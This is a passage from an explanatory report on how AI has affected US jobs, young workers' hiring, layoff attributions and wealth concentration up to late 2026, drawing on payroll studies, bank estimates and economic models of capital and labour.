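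Layoffs blamed on AI more than doubled while total layoffs fell. AI may have replaced more people, but employers may also have started blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count is not an independent measure of what caused each cut.

The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI's ability to replace people can't have grown that much in a month, but a few large announcements can move the total, and some of them cover several years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

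Blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes is known as AI washing. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) explains that it can make cost-cutting look like part of an investment strategy, which often pleases the stock market. The paper also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged the practice. Peter Cappelli, who studies management at the University of Pennsylvania, told CFO Brew that some of these layoff announcements are "the kind of thing investors want to hear".

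Companies exaggerate their use of AI in other ways too. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) uses difference-in-differences to study Chinese firms, including some that talked about AI a great deal before 2022 but invested little in it. After ChatGPT came out, these firms talked about AI even more and invested less, relative to others in their industries. This suggests that public interest in AI can change what firms say without a matching change in what they do, though the study isn't about layoffs.

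Employers sometimes have a reason to hide AI's role instead. In March 2025, New York State added a question to the form that firms file before mass layoffs, asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes that such an admission could damage a firm's reputation. A firm may therefore give investors and the state different accounts. Neither New York's zero nor the national 21 percent is a reliable estimate of AI's effect.

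Job losses can be hard to classify even when a company is honest about why it made them. A company might dismiss staff who make one product to pay for AI that it will use on another. AI does none of the dismissed workers' tasks, but their loss still passes the cause test because they would have kept their jobs if the company hadn't wanted to buy AI.

Layoff counts also leave out people who would have been hired if AI hadn't filled the job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) compares runs of a simulated labour market over the same period with and without AI workers. When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, firms dismissed about 22 people, and all but four of them had jobs again by the end. Yet about 12 fewer people were in work than in the run without AI. About five of those 12 jobs would have been lost even if firms had been unable to dismiss anyone, because AI filled openings that people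 would otherwise have filled. Counting every dismissal would therefore have overstated the loss by nearly double, while counting only dismissed people who were still out of work would have missed two thirds of it. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and aren't a forecast.

### The rival causes

Each of the three effects has several other possible causes, and most of them should leave traces that AI would not:

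| Effect | Rival cause | How it could produce the effect | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Interest rates | Dearer credit makes firms hire less | Hiring recovers after rates fall |
| Jobs | Pandemic over-hiring | Firms have more staff than they need | The firms that grew most in 2021 cut most |
| Jobs | Tax changes | From 2022, US firms had to spread their deductions for research costs, including many programmers' pay, over several years | Programmers suffer more than other exposed workers, and less after Congress eased the rule in 2025 |
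| Jobs | Offshoring | Firms move work to cheaper countries | The same occupation grows abroad |
| Jobs | Education | More graduates compete for the same posts | Graduates struggle even though the number of posts is steady |
| Wealth | Share prices | Any rise benefits people who already own shares | Owners of firms unconnected with AI gain too |
| Wealth | Tax policy | Lower taxes on capital or inheritance let owners keep more | The gap widens after the law changes, in all industries |
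| Isolation | Smartphones | People spend free time on a screen | Time with others falls before chatbots appear |
| Isolation | Remote work | People see colleagues less often | The fall is largest in jobs that people can do from home |
| Isolation | Living alone | People have no company at home | People who never use AI are affected too |

Share prices are the hardest of these to separate from AI's effect, because AI is one of the things that move them. Suppose a founder's shares in an AI company rise from $10 billion to $20 billion while shares in companies unconnected with AI rise 30 percent. The general rise in the market could account for $3 billion of her gain, and AI for the other $7 billion. But if hopes for AI also lifted the rest of the market, part of the $3 billion is due to AI too.

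Causes can also work together. A firm short of cash because of high interest rates might replace its clerks with AI to save on wages. It would have kept them if credit had been cheap or if AI couldn't do their work. Each cause therefore accounts for all of the job losses, so it makes no sense to divide the losses between them in percentages that add up to 100. The same might be true of Irene Chang's 450 applications.

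### What the comparisons leave out

Even a perfect comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs measures only the difference between them. Suppose AI eliminates 10 percent of jobs in exposed occupations, and the people who lose work spend less in shops and restaurants, so unexposed occupations lose 4 percent of their jobs. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 6 percent, which understates the loss in exposed occupations and misses the loss in unexposed ones. If AI instead made the country richer and unexposed occupations grew by 4 percent, the same method would give 14 percent and overstate the overall damage.

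To estimate the effect on the whole economy, researchers have to assume how workers, customers and money move between the groups they compare. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to do this in their study of robots when they allowed for trade between areas. Under different assumptions, the same comparison can lead to an estimate of a national loss or gain.

Trials on individuals can also miss part of AI's effect, because a technology can have different effects when everyone uses it. Suppose 12 friends play football every week and need at least 11 players. If one of them stays at home with an AI companion, the game goes ahead. If three do, the game is cancelled and the other nine miss it too. A trial that pays one of the three to give up the companion would find no effect on how often he plays, because the group would still be one player short. Researchers could randomise whole towns or schools instead,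 but that is expensive and hard to arrange, and no one can do it with a whole country's labour market.

Describing a world without AI is even harder. Today's AI grew out of existing data, cloud computing and online platform businesses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had data centres, customers and large profits before chatbots became popular, and they used all three to build and sell AI. Without AI, they would still have been rich and would have invested the money in something else. Any estimate of how much AI added to their owners' wealth therefore depends on a guess about those other investments.

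The estimated effect of AI can also depend on what counts as AI. Social media companies used machine learning to select posts for users long before they offered chatbots. If a teenager spends her evening scrolling instead of seeing friends, a researcher who counts those systems as AI would attribute the lost evening to AI, while one who counts only chatbots would treat it as part of the baseline.

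## Jobs: what the evidence shows by late 2026

Four years after ChatGPT came out, most researchers who have looked for large job losses across the US economy haven't found them. But several have found signs that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Researchers mainly disagree about how large this effect is and how much of it is due to AI.

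### The canaries

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The study first appeared in 2025, and the August 2026 revision includes data up to June.

Payroll records are useful here because they cover enough people to separate 23-year-old software developers from 45-year-old ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which is public and updated monthly, uses payroll records from about 25,000 firms. In November 2022, those firms employed 4.6 million of the workers it tracks. The researchers sort more than 730 occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release.

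The study finds that AI has not displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened from 15 percent in the data for July 2025, and it comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines occur mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where people use AI more to assist their work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Employers have so far adjusted the number of jobs and not base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares.

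It's easy to misread the 19 percent as a fall of 19 percent. A footnote in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the note in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen introduced the revision, gives the underlying changes. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If both start at 100, then

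exposed employment ÷ less exposed employment = 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

which is 19 percent short of 1. To keep pace, the exposed occupations would have needed 110 young workers for every 100 they started with, and they have 89. Of the 21 missing workers, 11 reflect an actual fall and 10 reflect growth that happened elsewhere. So nearly half the gap is there because other occupations grew.

This matters because both kinds of occupation recruit from the same young people. Suppose each starts with 100 young workers, and five people who would have become programmers become care assistants instead. The first group then has 95 workers and the second has 105, so the same calculation gives a gap of almost 10 percent, although only five people changed course and all of them have jobs. Some of this may be happening. AI can do little of a home health aide's work, and the dashboard shows that employment of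 these aides has grown fastest among the youngest workers. Someone who trained as an analyst and became an aide is still employed, though possibly at much lower pay.

The pattern is clearest among software developers and customer service representatives, where employment has dropped sharply for the youngest workers and grown for older ones. Employment trends differ little by age among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI.

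The dashboard also shows that in the most exposed fifth of occupations, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT came out, compared with 2.5 percent for young men. But young women have also done worse in the least exposed fifth, where their employment has grown by 1.3 percent a year, compared with 2.7 percent for young men. The gap in growth between the most and least exposed occupations is therefore similar for both sexes, at 5.8 percentage points for women and 5.2 for men. The researchers conclude that AI-related differences between the sexes arise mainly because more women work in exposed occupations.

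### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused, but they think AI may be playing a meaningful part. They have also tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, when they account for remote work and for how strongly rising interest rates affect different jobs, and when they measure AI exposure in other ways.

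They also point out that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers. If firms had only been reversing their pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped about there.

Employment has fallen among young people in occupations that depend heavily on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend more on knowledge gained through practice. High interest rates could explain why beginners have fared worse than experienced workers, but it's harder to see why they would reduce employment most in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

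Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several substantial reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence started before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, particularly because of differences in the education, health care and public administration sectors, so the national gap may be smaller.

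A firm that is shrinking for its own reasons will hire fewer young people in every occupation, so the researchers also make estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring. They caution that after they improved their data processing, these estimates still pointed in the same direction but became more sensitive to how the calculation was set up. A precise figure for AI's effect is unreliable if reasonable choices give noticeably different answers.

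With the dashboard's fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The dashboard's makers attribute the earlier decline mostly to other causes. This brings their view closer to that of Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations started falling before ChatGPT existed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Morgan Frank and colleagues, reports the same finding. Interest rates may have started the decline and AI may have prolonged it. SIEPR considers this plausible because by 2024 far more firms were using AI and the models were much better. If so, the 19 percent gap, which is measured from November 2022, includes more than a year of decline that AI probably didn't cause.

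Other studies have found similar patterns. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger that also found a decline in junior employment. SIEPR also cites studies of British data and of US government records. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found "suggestive evidence" that hiring of younger workers had slowed in exposed occupations. This agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to ADP's customers. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because these studies also compare jobs that may differ in ways other than AI exposure.

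### Why national figures hardly move

Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall would have equaled 1.4 percent of all jobs. Many worked in other occupations, so the actual share was smaller. A serious problem for people like Irene Chang can therefore be almost invisible in figures for the whole workforce.

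The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies those wider figures by tracking the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing clerks on a large scale, the clerks' share would shrink. In *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, published by Brookings, the lab's researchers report that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise either.

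They also compared those months with similar periods after the introduction of computers and the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. Kolko, who dates the two earlier eras from 1984 and 1996 in his review for Brookings, describes the pace as similar. He adds that recent changes are less dramatic than those of the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when workers moved from farms to factories and then into offices and professional services.

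The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it doesn't contradict the canaries study. The researchers acknowledge that their method might miss small, early effects, though they think it would clearly detect large ones.

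Unemployment figures show a similar pattern. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points for those in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting many people out of work, one would expect a clearly larger rise in the most exposed group. However, such figures usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as an analyst doesn't count as an unemployed analyst, even if she has applied for analyst jobs. The comparison therefore detects layoffs better than reduced hiring.

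The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish data on workers' adoption of AI to the firms that employ them. According to SIEPR's summary of the study, AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but it had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI quickly makes its users redundant. The study is less informative about beginners, because people who weren't hired have no job in which to adopt AI.

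Unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR. But part of graduates' difficulty began long before AI. The economists Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak compared young college graduates with young people who had only finished high school. According to a summary of their study by All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had narrowed to its lowest level since the late 1970s, mainly because graduates had been finding jobs more slowly for decades.

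That long decline helps explain why the canaries gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. If exposed occupations recruit more graduates than others, anything that makes it harder for graduates to find work will look partly like an effect of AI. By the cause test, AI accounts for at most part of graduate unemployment, and nobody has convincingly measured how much.

### The missing white-collar jobs

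In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining, published a much larger estimate. Their report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had followed its path from 2005 to 2019. The report says the missing workers "aren't being laid off" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*), but were never hired.

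White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now 31.9 million, about 1.5 million below the level it would have reached on the old trend, which is about 33.4 million. Roughly 800,000 of that shortfall is jobs the trend would have added but that never existed, so the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the trend line. If growth without AI would have been roughly 0.7 percentage points a year slower after 2019 than before, for whatever reason, there would be no shortfall.

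The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. It also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share hardly changed in the broader economy. This fits the canaries study, though the effect is small and the industries that use AI most also hired most freely in 2021.

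RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but someone outside RAISE US should check the trend line.

Economists at Goldman Sachs arrive at a far smaller number because they try to estimate AI's own effect, including the jobs it adds. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (April 2026) put the net loss at about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, or some 190,000 in total, and the rise in unemployment at 0.1 percentage points. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that in June the bank estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

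Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, less than half the monthly net job loss it estimated in June. Companies' explanations are unreliable, but one would expect a gap in this direction if AI mostly reduces hiring rather than causing layoffs. Goldman sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August it still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, Goldman said in a memo that they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

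Building data centres has meanwhile created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment exposed to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to construction in general. Lichtenberg concludes that AI's biggest measurable effect on hiring so far comes from its hardware. That may be true, but these jobs come from spending on AI rather than from its use, and they end when the buildings are finished. They also do little for workers who lack the skills for them, such as graphic designers with no electrical training. The continuity view depends on technology creating lasting new tasks for people, and a construction boom is weak evidence of that.

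### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Average effects can be small even when the people affected do badly, as the handloom weavers did. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

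Mei found these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier waves of technological change. Goldman had studied those waves using records of individuals from 1979 onwards, and found that the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew more slowly than those of people who had lost jobs for other reasons. The displaced workers also remained more likely to lose another job. Over ten years, those who were young, college-educated or living in cities lost about half as much as the others. It's too early to know whether the same will be true of workers displaced by AI.

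Comparing displaced workers with one another makes sense because the whole job market has become harder for them. Among long-serving employees who lost full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found new ones, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the previous survey. But Mei's comparison sorts people by how exposed their old job was to AI, which doesn't show that AI caused them to lose it. If high interest rates had frozen hiring in the more exposed occupations, people who lost work in them would also have searched for longer.

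Mei's findings on age run opposite to those of the canaries study. Displaced workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than others to return to full-time work, while younger ones took about three weeks longer. Mei calls this encouraging, given the worries about recent graduates. But his figures cover only people who lost a job, so young workers may recover faster from a layoff and still find it harder than older people to get hired in the first place.

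The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026 and described the results in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Fortune, 2026). About 3 percent thought they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Twice as many had found a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labelling data, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised by how few had lost jobs.

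The result probably makes AI look better than it is, because Dixon's sample excluded people who were out of work, including anyone who had lost a job to AI and never found another. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* covers some of these missing people. In that 2025 poll of Americans who had lost a job in the past year, 13 percent blamed AI and 73 percent said it had nothing to do with their loss. Only 139 people answered, so the 13 percent represents about 18 of them. Workers also can't always know why they lost a job, and they know less about why an employer never called them back.

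Workers fear far more job loss than these reports show. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

### How quickly people and firms have taken up AI

The speed of adoption matters for the scale and speed test, but estimates of it differ enormously depending on what researchers count:

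| What researchers count | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US business establishments, late 2026 (Census Bureau survey, as Lichtenberg reports) | 25% |
| Business customers of Ramp, an expense management company, that pay for AI (SIEPR) | Over 50% |
| US workers, end of 2025 (Hartley and colleagues) | Mid-to-high 30s |
| Employed people in a household survey, 2026 (SIEPR) | Over 40% |
| Employees, as estimated by executives (SIEPR) | Over 80% |

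The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank's headquarters as one establishment each. Large organisations are more likely to use AI, so if a quarter of establishments use it, they can employ much more than a quarter of workers. Ramp's customers include unusually many technology firms. Workers can also use a chatbot that their employer has not bought or approved.

People can adopt AI faster than they could adopt personal computers or the internet, because they don't have to buy an expensive machine or wait for someone to install a cable. The Yale researchers compare access to chatbots with the spread of social media. New models also reach their users almost at once, whereas in 1990 people had to buy a better computer to get the improvements.

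For firms, the comparison with the PC is closer. American companies invested heavily in PCs in the 1980s, but SIEPR notes that measurable economic returns didn't appear until the late 1990s. Firms first had to buy other software, retrain staff and reorganise departments. Robert Solow, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Kolko dates the commercial computer era from 1984, which would put Solow's remark about three years into it, while late 2026 is four years after ChatGPT's release.

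Most firms that use AI still use it for only a few things. In Census data that SIEPR cites, 5 percent of firms report any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. But adoption may be speeding up. The current adoption rate of 25 percent is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

Firms also use AI differently from individuals. When the Yale researchers looked at Anthropic's data in 2025, about half of the use of its chatbot consisted of people getting help with their work. Among businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their own software, 77 percent of use was automation. Individuals have adopted AI at a speed that has few precedents, but this kind of adoption threatens jobs less than the slower kind, in which a firm redesigns a whole process around AI.

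### How the predictions have fared

The evidence so far best fits the continuity view, whose defenders correctly expected changes in employment to lag far behind improvements in AI. Even managers overestimated the pace of job cuts. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's annual survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction in 2026, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Older forecasts made a similar mistake. Anthropic's study cites a well-known attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

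However, a slow start only modestly supports the view. Computers also had little visible effect in 1987, but they later reduced the share of middle-wage jobs, with lasting harm to particular groups. If the gap for young workers keeps widening, that would fit this history. It would be harder to reconcile with the most reassuring version of the view, in which displaced people soon find comparable work.

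Some forecasts from people who think AI is different in kind now look too dramatic, at least on timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The US rate was 4.1 percent in July 2026. That month Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

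The theory behind the difference-in-kind view has barely been tested, though. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until machines can do most tasks, so both they and their opponents would expect steady employment in 2026. A more useful sign would be the gap reaching older workers as AI learned what people now learn through experience. The dashboard already shows faint signs of this among workers up to age 34. Another useful sign would be that less exposed occupations had also stopped growing, which would leave young people without the alternative that many seem to have now.

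The evidence so far is mostly unfavourable to the amplifier view. Goldman finds that people who lose AI-exposed jobs do about as badly as people displaced by earlier technologies, and the occupational mix is changing at roughly the pace it did in the computer and internet eras.

AI layoffs could rise suddenly in a recession. Joseph Briggs, another Goldman economist, found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects the present market, with little hiring or firing, to last one more year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The bank estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers. If employers made most of those cuts within a few months during a recession, the people affected would all be looking for jobs when the fewest firms were hiring.

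## Wealth: whether AI concentrates it in a new way

If an employer uses AI instead of hiring a worker, the money it would have spent on wages goes to others. Customers may get some through lower prices, an AI company may get some in fees, and shareholders may keep the rest as profit. How much AI concentrates wealth depends largely on that split.

AI could also make the rich richer without replacing any workers, by raising the price of shares they already own. Or a few AI companies could gain so much market power that they earn unusually high profits for decades. Both have happened with earlier technologies, so they fit the continuity view. People disagree more about whether AI will permanently move income from workers to owners of capital, because in the past the growth of capital tended to raise wages, which limited the owners' gains.

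### Rising share prices

The richest 1 percent of US households held 32.5 percent of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31.1 percent a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). This is the highest share since the series began in 1989 (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). The bottom half held 2.3 percent.

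Stocks made up a record 33 percent of American wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*. The richest tenth of households own about 87 percent of that stock, and Beren puts the share of the top 1 percent at about 51 percent.

Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* that household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, to $195.9 trillion, and that stocks accounted for $10.7 trillion of the increase. The top 1 percent began the quarter with 31.7 percent of $183.1 trillion, or about $58 trillion. If they received 51 percent of the gain in stocks, their wealth rose by about $5.5 trillion to $63.5 trillion. That is 32.4 percent of the new total, very close to the share the Federal Reserve measured. By this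 rough calculation, higher stock prices and the fact that the rich already owned most stocks explain almost all of the increase in the top 1 percent's share of wealth that quarter.

This kind of gain can reverse. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and if AI companies earn less than investors hope, the top 1 percent will lose more than anyone else. Falling house prices have hurt the bottom half of households in the past, because most of their wealth is in mortgaged homes. Their share of total wealth peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992 and dropped below 1 percent after the housing crash.

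It's harder to say how much of the rise in share prices is due to AI. Axios calls the rally AI-driven, but the very rich were pulling away before chatbots became popular. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that since 2019 the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent. It can be hard to tell how much of even a single fortune comes from AI. Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, when SpaceX shares began trading, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). SpaceX makes rockets as well as AI, and its share price doesn't show how much investors are paying for each.

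### The market power of a few AI companies

In his July 2026 speech, Barr drew on *Concentrating Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra about why a few companies might come to dominate AI. One reason is economies of scale. If training a model costs $10 billion, a company with a billion customers needs $10 from each to cover the cost, while a rival with 100 million needs $100. The larger company can charge less, win more customers and spend more on its next model. Another reason is economies of scope. A model that writes computer code can also answer customers' questions, so a company that leads in one market can enter another cheaply.

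Railways and software also had economies of scale, and a few very productive firms were taking over many markets well before ChatGPT. The feedback from AI to AI research may be new. Suppose a leading company's own model lets it do 17 months of research in ten months, while a rival without such a model does only ten months of research in that time. The leader's head start grows by seven months every ten months. If the leader sells the same model to its rival, or the rival copies it, the head start stops growing. The feedback concentrates the market only if companies can keep their best models to themselves.

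Barr considers two extremes, without predicting either. In one, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity, and start-ups and small businesses get tools as good as anyone's. In the other, a few firms dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners. Other businesses can't get the best AI, so their productivity grows more slowly and they fall further behind. Following Korinek and Vipra, Barr regards competition as essential to spreading the gains, but adds that it wouldn't be enough to reduce inequality.

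History gives some reason to doubt that the companies that build AI will keep most of the profit. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, points out that the people who gained most from railways were those who could now move goods cheaply, not the railways' owners. But the essay also describes a change in who can invest. Private companies, whose shares the public can't buy, now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Trammell and Patel think this is partly because outsiders find it hard to judge the value of secret technology, while a large investor can afford to examine it.

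One of their examples was Musk's company xAI, in which ordinary savers couldn't invest. Musk's AI business has since reached the stock market as part of SpaceX, but anyone who bought shares in June paid a price that already reflected the business's growth while it was private.

### How capital could take the workers' share

In the simple model of tasks and wages, the elasticity of substitution (how easily capital can stand in for labour) was fixed at 1. At that value, adding capital doesn't change how workers and owners divide income. Economists use a more general formula to see what happens at other values:

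Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y, K and L are output, capital and labour, as before. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production, and r determines how easily capital and labour can replace each other.

As in the task model, a worker and a unit of capital each earn what one more of them would add to output. From the formula, that gives

wage = (1 − a) × L^(r − 1) × Y^(1 − r)

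return on capital = a × K^(r − 1) × Y^(1 − r)

Dividing the wage by the return on capital shows that if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the return, firms use about 1/(1 − r) percent more capital per worker. This number, the elasticity of substitution, is 2 when r is 0.5 and 0.5 when r is −1.

The wage formula also gives the labour share:

labour share = (1 − a)L^r ÷ [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

If the elasticity is above 1, r is positive, so K^r grows as capital grows and the labour share falls. If the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, so K^r shrinks as capital grows and the labour share rises.

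Suppose a is 0.4 and there is one unit of labour. With one unit of capital, output is 1, the wage is 0.60 and the labour share is 60 percent, whatever the elasticity. The results differ enormously once capital has grown to 100 units:

| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 99% | 1.64 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 6.31 | 60% | 3.79 | 0.025 |
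| 2 | 21.16 | 13% | 2.76 | 0.18 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, there are too few workers to use the extra capital, so the owners' total income falls from 0.40 to about 0.01 even though they have a hundred times as much capital. At an elasticity of 2, the return on each unit of capital falls by only about half, so the owners' total income rises 46-fold.

Workers in that second economy get 13 percent of income, yet their wage has grown 4.6-fold, and they earn more than the workers who get 99 percent of a much smaller output. In the US, pay has also risen while the labour share has fallen, though on a much smaller scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the labour share reached a record low.

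The wage rises in this example because only the amount of capital changes. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage can collapse because machines also take over tasks that only people could do before. AI could increase capital and take over such tasks at the same time, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether workers would end up richer or poorer.

### Piketty's argument, moved to the future

Trammell and Patel base their argument on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on it, so their wealth grows faster until something such as a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts that growth. His argument requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to be above 1, because otherwise the return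 on capital would fall so fast as capital accumulated that the owners' share of income would shrink.

Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own all the wells in a desert. Any one owner can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total, and everyone who drinks it benefits. Similarly, when rich families saved more, they lowered the return on one another's capital and raised the wages of the people who worked with it.

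They expect advanced AI and robots to stop this correction from working. Once machines no longer need people to run them, additional machines can keep producing more value, and nearly all income would go to their owners, so a person's income would depend on their wealth.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all kinds of wealth became equally productive and nobody earned anything from work, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

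Trammell and Patel expect worse than that, because people own different kinds of capital. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a modest house does not help make robots or electricity. The land under it might become valuable if robot factories needed the space, but a typical house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so very little of its price reflects land a factory could use. Shares in companies should gain far more, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022.

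Even this inequality would eventually stop growing if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Suppose instead that one family has $10 million, earns 10 percent a year and reinvests four fifths of that, while another has $1 million, earns 8 percent and reinvests half. The first fortune grows by 8 percent a year and the second by 4 percent. After 50 years the first family has $469 million and the second about $7 million, so the gap has grown from 10 to 1 to 66 to 1. Today the second family's children might close some of the gap by working, but in a fully automated economy there would be little work they could do that a machine couldn't.

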